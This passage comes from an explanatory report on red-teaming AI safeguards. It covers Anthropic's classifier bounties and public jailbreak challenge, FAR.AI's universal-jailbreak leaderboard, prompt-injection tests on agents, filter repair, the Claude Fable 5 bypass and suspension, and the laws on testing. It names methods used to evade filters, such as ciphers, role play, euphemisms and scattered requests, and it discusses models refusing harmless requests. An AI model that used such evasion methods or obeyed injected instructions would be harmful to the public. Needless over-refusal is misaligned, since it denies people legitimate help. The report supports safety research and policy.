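This comparison somewhat understates the effectiveness of refusal training. The participants were attacking a model that already had it, so they had little reason to send the plain requests that it handles best. The table shows how each safeguard performs against skilled attackers, who are a small minority of users.

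Anthropic's automated test of a later filter, which covered only chemical weapons, had a similar result. The researchers generated thousands of jailbreak prompts and removed those that failed against a model without safeguards. The test set contained 5,681 prompts that used techniques missing from the filter's training data. According to Anthropic's summary, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 86% of the prompts with only refusal training and to 4.4% with the filter added, so the filter stopped about 95% of the attacks that got past refusal training.

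An answer could count as harmful by covering only a quarter of the topics in an unrestricted model's answer. This was a lower bar than in the bounty, which makes the 4.4% more impressive. But the program fixed every prompt in advance, so it couldn't change its approach after a refusal, as the people in the bounty could.

### The public challenge of February 2025

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by the filters. The challenge had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. Its chart also shows 339 people passing the first question, so the count seems to leave out anyone who failed it.

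Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four entrants, one of them a two-person team, passed them all in the next two days. Anthropic judged that the team had found a universal jailbreak. It called another entrant's method borderline, because he had to supply parts of the last answer himself and make substantial changes for some of the other questions. The other two got detailed answers to all eight questions, but neither used a single method that met the contest's definition of universal. The successful techniques included ciphers, role play and replacing the names of dangerous chemicals with harmless words.

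The automatic grader was a Claude model with its own refusal training, and it refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% on the fourth question. Most people ran it again when this happened. Anthropic found that another run would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of submissions, and it regraded the work of two people who had passed seven levels but not the eighth.

### Why did the two contests end differently?

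The filters in the contests were probably very different. Anthropic doesn't give a refusal rate for the one in the public challenge, but it was presumably much closer to the later, practical version than to the strict prototype. Participants spent a similar amount of time on each contest, so effort doesn't explain the different results.

The rules also made the public challenge easier for attackers. They could check answers with the grader immediately and as often as they liked, whereas people in the bounty got feedback on a finished report. Anthropic points out that a real attacker would have no grader and would have to follow the instructions to find out whether they worked. Anthropic also left the filter unchanged all week. In a real product, it could have investigated accounts that kept triggering the filter and retrained the filter against the attacks those users had found.

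The bounty paid for partial success, so a participant with six answers could submit a report for some money. The public challenge offered no money until its third day, when Anthropic announced $10,000 for the first person to pass every level and $20,000 for the first to do it with a universal jailbreak. This gave people a strong reason to continue past the sixth or seventh level. Anthropic paid the four winners a total of $55,000.

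Anthropic blurs the two contests in its January 2026 summary of the second generation, where it writes that a bug bounty on the first generation found one universal jailbreak. That jailbreak came from the public challenge, and the invited bounty found none.

### The second generation

Before replacing the first design, Anthropic tested it again with thresholds only as strict as a product would need, setting the filters to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of conversations. This time people found four jailbreaks that got the model to answer all the questions, which strongly suggests that much of the prototype's success came from its strictness.

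Cunningham and colleagues describe two weaknesses in the old design. Attackers could get a forbidden request past the input filter by scattering it through harmless-looking text and having the model reassemble it. They could also have the model answer in code words that the output filter couldn't interpret. The exchange classifier addressed both weaknesses.

These tricks make the model's answers less accurate, because it has to solve a puzzle while it answers. The researchers tested two of them on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 got 74.2% right normally, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. A novice who got instructions this way couldn't tell which steps were wrong. However, one attack reduced accuracy much less than the other, which suggests that attackers could find a trick that reduces it even less.

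Anthropic then ran bounties on three newer designs. In the table, a jailbreak is high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards gives.

| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Per 1,000 attempts | Jailbreaks that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 4 |
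| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 1 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0 |
| Final system, a probe followed by a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0 |

Red teamers took 100 hours to find the one jailbreak that got every question answered despite the exchange classifier. They attacked the final system, which protected Claude Sonnet 4.5, for about 1,736 hours and found only one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours to find.

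Bounty hunters made 569,000 attempts on the system with two classifiers in sequence without finding a universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote, however, that experts working outside the bounty did find some, using substantial effort and automated tools. The same could easily happen to the final system, which faced about a third as many attempts.

The numbers are also too small to rank the newer designs. Suppose the final system were no better than the original one. At 0.0187 per thousand, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average. For rare, independent events, the chance of finding at most one would be:

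$$e^{-3.7}(1+3.7) \approx 0.12$$

A result this good would therefore happen about 12% of the time by luck alone. If the final system were exactly as strong as the exchange classifier, it would happen nearly half the time. These figures are only a rough guide, because attempts by people who learn from their failures are not independent, but they show that a single jailbreak is weak evidence.

Changes to the rules could have made the last two systems look either weaker or stronger. For these systems, Anthropic gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria and raised the top reward to $35,000, which should have helped attackers. It also cut the rewards for jailbreaks that answered fewer questions, so people may have reported fewer of them. The final system is probably better than the first design, since it also fixes known weaknesses, but the size of the improvement is unknown.

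### The same attacks on four companies' models

Anthropic designed all of these tests and ran them on its own models. A July 2026 test by the nonprofit FAR.AI makes it possible to compare companies. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the test's 1,500 attacks, each of which started from one of 23 basic strategies, such as asking the model to fill in the missing part of a document. The researchers could add a persona, an encoding or a follow-up question, for more than 100 million possible combinations. A program drew 1,000 at random, and one experienced red teamer put together the other 500.

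The researchers tested the attacks in three rounds because running every attack on every request would have taken too many resources. They first tried each attack on eight requests in each of five risk areas. Attacks that worked on at least half of the requests in an area moved on to 24 new requests in that area. Those that again worked on at least half moved on to the full set of 72, where they had to work on three quarters to count as universal.

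Of the random and expert-guided attacks combined, 448 were universal against Grok 4.5 and 249 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. None were universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The 448 attacks reflect fewer than 448 separate weaknesses, because many of them share the same few ingredients. The red teamer's attacks worked best in the same areas as the random ones, so expertise mostly made it quicker to exploit weaknesses that the random attacks had already found.

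Random search cost about $278 per universal jailbreak for Gemini and $58 for Grok. The $14,200 minimum for the other two models is a 95% confidence limit and assumes that a universal jailbreak exists. These costs depend heavily on the method. For individual risk areas, Grok's ranged from $102 to $206 when the attacker screened attacks cheaply first, and from $719 to $954 when the attacker tested each one in full. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, gives $24 for cyberattacks on Grok, while the technical report gives $206. The models ranked in the same order under every setting the researchers tried, so the ranking is more reliable than the costs.

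The judge probably made the two weaker models look slightly better than they are. It combined three automatic checks by a small OpenAI model. When Timm and colleagues compared its decisions with human labels on 600 answers, it missed 23.6% of the real successes and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. The human reviewers found no successes among 200 answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, predecessors of the two models that did well, which makes it less likely that the newer models' zeros are the judge's mistake.

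### Where the filters were

FAR.AI also sent all 360 of its requests without any jailbreak, ten times each, and recorded how often the company's system rejected a request before the model wrote anything. These rejections almost certainly come from a filter, because a model trained to refuse writes its own refusal. The table compares these rates with the cost of finding a universal jailbreak.

| Area of risk | Grok 4.5: blocked in advance | Grok 4.5: cost | Gemini 3.1 Pro: blocked in advance | Gemini 3.1 Pro: cost | GPT-5.6 Sol: blocked in advance |
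|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 39% | $102 | 1% | $307 | 1% |
| Biological | 82% | none found | 99% | none found | 90% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 6% | $136 | 0% | $393 | 11% |
| Explosives | 0% | $164 | 0% | $316 | 8% |
| Cyber | 0% | $206 | 0% | $581 | 88% |

Claude Fable 5 is not in the table because its filter blocked 100% of the requests in every area.

Grok and Gemini blocked most plain requests in advance only in biology, which was also the only area where neither had a universal jailbreak. The older Grok 4.3 had ten universal jailbreaks in biology under the expert-guided attacks. This is good evidence that input filters made the difference, because Grok and Gemini were presumably trained to refuse requests in the other areas too.

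The pattern has exceptions. Grok blocked 39% of chemical requests in advance, but chemistry was still its easiest area to break. A filter that recognises only some plain requests will probably miss most disguised ones. GPT-5.6 Sol blocked almost no chemical requests in advance, yet none of the 1,500 attacks was universal against it in chemistry. Better refusal training could explain this, and so could a filter that checks the model's reasoning or answers, which would not show up in these figures. To find out, testers would need OpenAI to let them switch off the layers one at a time.

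Refusal training looks much better when nobody uses a jailbreak. Gemini had almost no input filtering outside biology, but in ten tries at each of the 360 requests, it gave a harmful answer to only one. GPT-5.6 Sol also answered one, Claude Fable 5 answered none, and Grok answered 15, all technical questions that didn't state a harmful purpose. Gemini's safeguards could therefore handle someone who kept repeating a request, but not someone who spent a few hundred dollars on known jailbreak techniques.

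### Attacks outside the fixed set

In FAR.AI's tests, Timm and colleagues left out every method that adjusts an attack to the target's responses, because running such methods on hundreds of requests would have been too expensive. They acknowledge that these methods can be particularly effective against the strongest models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. They also tested only chat, with no agents or tools.

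FAR.AI rewrote published attacks instead of copying them, but developers could still prepare for the public ideas behind them. The results therefore can't show how well a model would resist an attack based on a new idea. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol, but others have reported one.

The threshold also excludes partial failures. An attack that worked on 70% of the requests about explosives would not count as universal, although it would be very useful to someone building a bomb. However, the researchers didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct, so some of the 448 jailbreaks may produce instructions that don't work.

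### Government testers and hijacked agents

Cunningham and colleagues thank the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), CAISI in the United States and FAR.AI for red-teaming versions of the second generation. They don't say whether any of the testers found universal jailbreaks that the bounty missed, or how many hours that took. The number of expert hours needed to break each new model would be easier to compare over time than bounty totals, because nobody knows how skilled the average bounty participant was.

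The two institutes have been more open about prompt injection. They worked with Gray Swan, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta on the competition that CAISI analysed, and staff from all of them co-wrote the resulting paper (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Gray Swan's *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) gives the final count as 464 attackers and more than 272,000 attacks. The attackers had to hijack an agent without the user noticing. This made the task harder, but a thief would also want to hide the attack, since a user who sees the agent sending files to a stranger can stop it.

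Repeated attempts also help attackers against agents. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks on a model from late 2025. The attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the last two figures would be 38% and over 99%. Evidently the attacks succeeded early in some situations and failed all 100 times in others.

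In December 2026, Gray Swan's tracker showed much lower figures for the best current models. Within 15 attacks, prompt injections compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5%, with Anthropic's models close behind, according to iAfrica. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The attacks may have been weaker than those on Claude Opus 4.5, so the figures don't measure progress exactly, but the gap is large enough to suggest some progress.

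A good score on prompt injection doesn't show how well a model resists requests for help with weapons. Google's newest models lead this ranking, but FAR.AI broke the older Gemini 3.1 Pro's safeguards with few resources in four of five risk areas. Gray Swan itself found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken when an attacker persists.

In the tracker's results, open-weight models were also generally easier to manipulate than closed ones. This may be partly because a downloaded model comes without its developer's filters. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, argues that a business hosting its own copy of such a model needs to know that training has given the model reasonable protection. The business could add its own filter, but it can't tell from the published scores how much that would help.

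## How do findings change the policy, the model and the filter?

When a red team reports a failure, the developer has to confirm it, find out whether the policy, the model or the filter caused it, repair that part and test the repair. The developer also has to check that harmless requests still work, because the easiest way to stop an attack is to block everything that resembles it.

### From a report to a retest

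Suppose a tester reports that the pharmacy's chatbot recommended two Regular Strength tablets to someone who had already taken six Extra Strength caplets. Because the chatbot's answers vary, staff first send the same conversation to the same version of the system 50 times and count the failures. If it gives the bad advice 40 times, they can reproduce the failure reliably enough to work on it, and they can compare the failure rate after the repair with the original 40 in 50.

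The baseline matters because a rare failure may not show up in the replays even if the repair did nothing. If the failure rate was 80% before the repair, 50 clean replays are convincing evidence that it worked. But an unrepaired system with a 2% failure rate would have about a 36% chance of passing all 50, and the pharmacy would need about 150 clean replays to bring that chance below 5%.

Staff can reproduce a failure that a customer reports only if someone kept the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company keeps data from Claude Fable 5 customers for 30 days to study and fix jailbreaks. Anthropic admits that this policy causes real problems with customers.

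Staff then grade the finding's severity, perhaps on a scale, to decide how soon to deal with it. Anthropic promises to start putting preliminary measures in place for the most severe cyber jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

To find the cause, staff first check whether the policy forbids the answer. The pharmacy's policy covered doses above the label but not below it, so when the chatbot approved half a blood-pressure tablet, neither the model nor the filter broke a rule, and the policy needs to change. When the chatbot recommended four caplets at once and the filter blocked the answer, the model failed, although no customer was at risk. With the two kinds of Tylenol, both failed, because the model didn't add up the doses and the filter checked only the last product. Fixing either one would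 stop the bad advice.

A classifier trained on one conversation about Tylenol may learn to recognise that conversation and little else. Staff or a language model therefore writes variants with other brands, other units and customers who mention their earlier tablets only in passing. Staff use some variants for the repair and keep the rest for the retest, because a classifier can memorise its training examples.

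The retest should include the original conversation, the variants staff held back and older attacks the system already resisted, since retraining can undo earlier fixes. It should also include harmless requests, especially ones that resemble the attack. A customer who took six caplets last week and asks about two tablets today should still get an answer.

Passing this test doesn't protect the system from new attack methods. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute developed a more powerful one, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, in February 2026, a month after Anthropic published the tests of its second-generation filter.

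### Which part to repair

| Repair | Speed | What it covers | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the policy | Hours to write, but a trained model or classifier still has to learn the new rule | Every product under the policy, once something enforces it | A broad rule forbids useful answers, and a narrow one leaves gaps |
| Retraining the model | Usually the slowest, because the whole model needs testing again | Every place the model runs, including products without a filter | The model may refuse harmless requests or change in unrelated ways |
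| Retraining the filter | Often days or weeks | Only products that use the filter | More blocked requests near the boundary, for everyone |

It is usually best to fix the filter first. The developer can retrain it without touching the model, test it on real traffic without blocking anything, and restore the old version if it performs badly. A company that also offers the model without the filter needs to retrain the model as well. If the policy is wrong, retraining either one will only make it apply the wrong rule more reliably.

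OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) is an early public account of how a developer fixed problems in a model. OpenAI worked on GPT-4 and its launch plan from August 2022 until the release in March 2023, and more than 50 outside experts attacked early versions. After the experts found that the model would help with dangerous chemicals, OpenAI collected extra training data to teach it to refuse such requests. It also used GPT-4 itself to classify answers during training, following a written rubric. The training rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and for not refusing safe ones.

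OpenAI needed the second reward because refusal training had made the model too cautious. For example, an early version refused to say where to find cheap cigarettes, although the request was legal. The finished version expressed disapproval of smoking but answered the question.

OpenAI reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for forbidden content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. The two are different models, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of the red team's findings. Jailbreaks still worked at launch, and OpenAI published examples. The company concluded that it also needed to monitor for abuse and be able to improve the model quickly after release.

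### Repairing a filter from one example

A developer that has just discovered a jailbreak may have only one example of it. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much a filter can learn from so little data. They argue that developers have repeatedly failed to build defences that no attack can beat, so developers should also learn to repair defences quickly.

Peng and colleagues used six published jailbreak strategies against GPT-4o and two small open-weight models. Llama Guard 2, a later version of Meta's guard model, checked the requests. For each strategy, the defender saw one successful attack. Another language model summarised how the attack worked, then tried up to 1,000 times to write similar attacks for other harmful requests. The researchers call this "jailbreak proliferation". Unlike automated red teaming, which looks for new kinds of attack, proliferation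 produces many variants of a known kind.

They then retrained the filter on these copies and on ordinary harmless requests, and set its threshold to keep the refusal rate the same. New attacks that used the same strategies succeeded 99.6% less often than before. The researchers also tested altered strategies that the filter had not seen, such as hiding requests in Morse code instead of a simple cipher. Attacks that used the altered strategies succeeded 93.6% less often.

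Much of the improvement came from the copies. After retraining on the original examples alone, attacks still succeeded 12% of the time on average across both kinds, and adding the copies cut that to about 1.3%. The researchers also had a model write search patterns that would match the attacks, much like the old lists of banned words. The patterns did well against attacks of the same kind but considerably worse against altered ones. This suggests that the retrained filter had learned something about the strategy as well as the wording.

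The results are encouraging, but the attackers in this experiment were easier to stop than real ones. Peng and colleagues chose the altered attacks in advance, so nobody tried to get past the repaired filter by studying it. They acknowledge that attackers who know how the repair works could design attacks against it.

Peng and colleagues also assumed that the developer would notice a successful jailbreak after the model had answered. A developer can't repair a failure that neither its monitoring nor a user has found. Even quick detection comes too late if a single answer can do great harm, and they say that rapid repair alone may be inadequate in such cases. Rapid repair suits misuse that takes many exchanges, because the developer may be able to stop the attacker partway.

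The test of harmless requests was fairly easy too. The requests came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, after automatic tools had removed inappropriate ones. The retrained filter refused only slightly more of them, but it had also trained on WildChat requests, which the researchers think partly explains this result. Few people in the collection ask the borderline questions that a security engineer asks every day, so a repair could make the filter much worse for those engineers without noticeably changing the average refusal rate.

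### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave a small group of trusted cyber defenders Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic said at launch that Fable's safeguards were stricter than ideal and that it aimed to reduce false positives later. It also said that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and its own teams had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

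Within days, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from looking for. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), which relies largely on unnamed sources here, Amazon showed the researchers' report to administration officials on Thursday evening, and at least five other companies also contacted officials. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reports that Amazon had told Anthropic first.

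On Friday, 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no further details.

The export-control directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model without a licence, whether in the United States or abroad. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., three days after its release.

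### What the government has said

The government had not disclosed the directive when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* appeared, so the best evidence of its reasons comes from reporters who saw the letter and from later testimony. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, says Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in the letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. He relied on powers over emerging technologies in a 2018 law, which an export-control expert said the department had never used before. Other experts doubted that the rules cover a model that people use only over the internet.

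Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, defended the decision before a House committee. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, as S&P Global (2026) reported in July. He said the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When a member of Congress asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, which is part of Commerce. He also confirmed that other agencies hadn't reviewed the letter before it went out, and said they didn't need to.

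None of these statements explains why the bypass itself was dangerous. Officials seem to have worried mainly about the powerful model behind the safeguards. One told Axios that the administration didn't regard other companies' models as national security threats because they didn't surpass the bar Mythos had set. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained that Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated instead of fixing the flaw or pausing access.

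### How serious was the bypass?

Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and set up Microsoft's first bug bounties, gives the most detailed independent account. Anthropic showed her the research paper and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that she appears to be the only outside expert who had read the paper.

By Moussouris's account, the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code that they had planted flaws in. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems. It did help when they made a different, common programming request, and they then needed several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work and says it was not a bypass.

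Anthropic said on 12 June that the vulnerabilities it had seen in a demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. In a fuller account on 30 June, it added that Fable 5 had in one case also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models, several could find the same vulnerabilities, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Every model it tested could write the exploit code, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

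If those tests are right, the bypass gave attackers nothing new for these particular flaws, so it would get the lowest rating on Anthropic's severity scale. But the tests are weaker evidence about what else the technique could do, because flaws that Haiku can exploit can't reveal what Fable 5 can do beyond Haiku. To learn whether the technique released abilities that weaker models lack, someone would have to try it on flaws those models miss. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos, but its published comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report.

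More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, they argued that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the restrictions did not cover a comparable OpenAI product. Many of them use such models at work, so their opinion of the models' abilities is worth taking seriously. Their opinion of the bypass itself is less useful, because Moussouris says they had not read the paper.

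Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who favours closer scrutiny of AI, told CyberScoop that export restrictions on frontier models may sometimes be justified. He objected to the lack of clear rules and questioned whether the administration was acting out of hostility to Anthropic.

The public evidence favours Anthropic and Moussouris on this finding. The government has published no technical evidence against them, but much of the evidence for them comes from Anthropic or from someone Anthropic gave access to.

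They still disagreed about what had failed. Anthropic treated the bypass as a minor miss by the filter, involving the kind of probably harmless request that it blocks as a precaution. Moussouris thought the rule was wrong, since defenders need this kind of help. The government thought the product was unsafe to offer at all. The first diagnosis calls for retraining the filter, the second for allowing the requests, and the third for withdrawing the model.

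### The new classifier and the return

Anthropic retrained the filter. On 26 June, the government let Mythos 5 return to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers but did not change the restrictions on Fable 5, according to Fortune (2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

In Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick is quoted attributing the change to a new evaluation of the risk that the models would end up in the wrong hands. Reuters reporters Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman saw his letter to Anthropic. Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for its current and future models and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

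According to Anthropic, the new classifier blocks the technique described in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the few cases that get through, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. It also says that researchers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, but this is Anthropic's summary of their opinion.

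The 99% applies to one technique. Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts it made or how the classifier handles altered versions. In the experiment by Peng and colleagues, after retraining, familiar attacks succeeded at 0.4% of the original rate and altered ones at 6.4%. Their filter and attacks were different, but outsiders could judge much better whether Anthropic's repair will last if it published a figure for altered versions.

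Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. It doesn't say how much more often, so nobody outside the company can weigh the extra false positives against the 99%.

Moussouris had predicted that any attempt to fix the behaviour would weaken the model for defenders. After Fable 5 returned, she wrote in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that this had happened. Most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5, so they get a weaker model whenever the filter reacts to their defensive work, while attackers can use foreign and open-weight models. She also expects every US developer to adopt oversensitive safeguards to avoid similar treatment. It is too early to say whether they will, but according to Thomas and colleagues, OpenAI had already limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small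 group of partners in June at the government's request.

Anthropic's tests of weaker models, its evidence that the bypass was harmless, are also evidence that its repair did little for security. The new classifier sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic found could identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report and write the same exploit code. For those flaws, the repair therefore doesn't hinder attackers and barely hinders defenders. It matters only for harder flaws that Fable 5 can find and Opus 4.8 can't. It might stop a criminal from finding those, but it would also deprive defenders of the better model. The repair may still be a reasonable precaution, and it came before the government lifted the controls.

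In September Anthropic changed the rule as well, allowing Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities. This was much closer to what Moussouris had wanted.

### Correcting a filter that blocked too much

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a filter that blocked almost every question about biology, and on 7 August 2026 it announced a narrower one. The company had decided that its policy covered too much, so it started by changing the policy.

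Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the filter's constitution and described harmless uses in much more detail. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes. Anthropic then generated new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still reacted to harmful requests and to biology research that could be used for both good and harm.

In the company's own tests, the update reduced biology-related fallbacks, in which a weaker model answers instead of Fable 5, by about 85% across its products. People can ask about symptoms, lab results and textbook biology with far fewer interruptions, and doctors get more help with clinical questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Claude Opus 5, so the model remains unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

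When Fable 5.1 came out in September, Axios also reported 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions. This may well be the August improvement again rather than a second 85% drop.

Anthropic did not publish a rate of missed harms for either version of the filter, saying only that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. The rate matters because the old filter blocked almost all biology questions, so it cannot have missed many openly dangerous ones, and a narrower filter is likely to miss more. If the old filter missed two of 1,000 dangerous requests in a test, the new one could miss four or 40 and still "generally trigger."

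Anthropic says the new classifier is better at telling harmless questions from dual-use ones, which could offset this. To show that it does, the company could run both versions on the same dangerous requests, with and without jailbreaks, and publish the share that each version missed. It has good reason to keep the requests secret, but the two percentages would help an attacker very little.

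## Who may red-team a model, who must, and who is told?

The European Union legally requires developers of the most powerful models to red-team them, while the main federal arrangements for testing models before release in the United States are voluntary. Outsiders who test a model without an invitation usually break the developer's terms of service, and in a few areas they may break criminal law. If they find a jailbreak, the developer may have no channel for reporting it, or may accept the report only if they promise to keep it secret.

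### The European duty

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning their capabilities could seriously harm public health, safety or fundamental rights on a large scale. To find and reduce systemic risks, developers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model". They must also secure the models against cyberattacks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

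This duty falls on the company that develops the model. A pharmacy that rents a model for its chatbot has no duty under Article 55 to check for bad dosing advice. The developer may not check for it either, because one chatbot's mistakes about painkillers are hardly a systemic risk. The article also doesn't specify who does the testing or how long it lasts. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) quotes the Act's documentation rules, which refer to "internal and/or external adversarial testing", so a developer can apparently comply using only its own staff.

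The Code of Practice gives more detail. Developers may use it to show that they comply with Article 55 until a European standard replaces it. Those that don't follow it must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, based its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) mainly on the Code. The draft is an example of the safety plan a developer might write. It always covers four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control over a model, and large-scale manipulation. It also provides for independent outside assessors, open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, and monitoring after release.

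For a model that could help a novice make a chemical or biological weapon, METR suggests that the developer verify that red teamers can't find a universal jailbreak in thousands of hours of testing, though it says the Code doesn't prescribe this. METR cites Anthropic's first test of its constitutional classifiers, which used a filter too strict for a real product. A developer could likewise pass with an overly strict filter and then release a looser one, so any such rule should require testers to attack the version that customers will get.

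Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce it only since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. Article 101 of the Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must treat what it obtains under Article 55 as confidential, so it may learn what a red team found while the model's customers do not.

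### Voluntary testing in the United States

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It instructs federal agencies to design a voluntary framework for testing models before release. The deadline was 1 August, according to a summary by the lawyers Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026).

Under the framework, a developer could ask the government whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using classified tests of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and work with the government to choose those partners. The order requires the agencies to create the framework, but developers don't have to use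 it. It also states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence or approval before release.

The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls the order voluntary in form but stresses how extensive a system it creates, including the classified benchmarks and the review period. Developers may also feel less free to refuse than the order's wording implies. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used export controls to force Claude Fable 5 offline.

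CAISI has separate agreements with major developers to test their models for national security risks before release. The agreements are also voluntary, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, and date back to a testing process set up under the Biden Administration. They cover biological and chemical weapons as well as cybersecurity, whereas the order's tests cover only cybersecurity. The order's tests also measure what a model can do, not how well its safeguards work.

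### Testing without an invitation

Anyone testing whether a public chatbot will write hate speech has to ask it for some. The developer's terms usually forbid this, and the developer may close the account without finding out why the person asked. Longpre and his 22 co-authors, who work on red teaming, security and law, knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, suspended accounts most often. It gave no warning or explanation when it repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its images plagiarised existing work. The lost subscriptions soon added up to hundreds of dollars, and Midjourney's bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts.

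Testers also worry about lawsuits. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorization or exceed the access they were given. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits against people who get around technical protections on copyrighted works. It is unclear how either law applies to a prompt typed into a chatbot. Longpre and colleagues note that when the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. That dispute is very different from a lawsuit against an academic over a jailbreak, but few academics would want to test the law themselves.

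Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who choose milder topics or share their findings only with close contacts. Many test Meta's Llama models because these can run on the researchers' own computers, where no company can close their accounts. The public therefore learns most about the models that are easiest to test, which may not be the ones most people use. These observations come from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, so they don't show how common such choices are, and they leave out anyone who was put off testing altogether.

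### The safe harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues asked companies to make two promises to people who test their models in good faith and follow rules on matters such as privacy and when to publish. The legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue them for this testing, and the technical safe harbour is a promise not to close their accounts for it.

The legal promise wouldn't require the company to approve testers in advance. In a dispute, testers would have to show they had followed the rules, so a criminal couldn't get protection just by claiming to be a researcher. The company couldn't be the only judge of good faith, because it might call any embarrassing test malicious.

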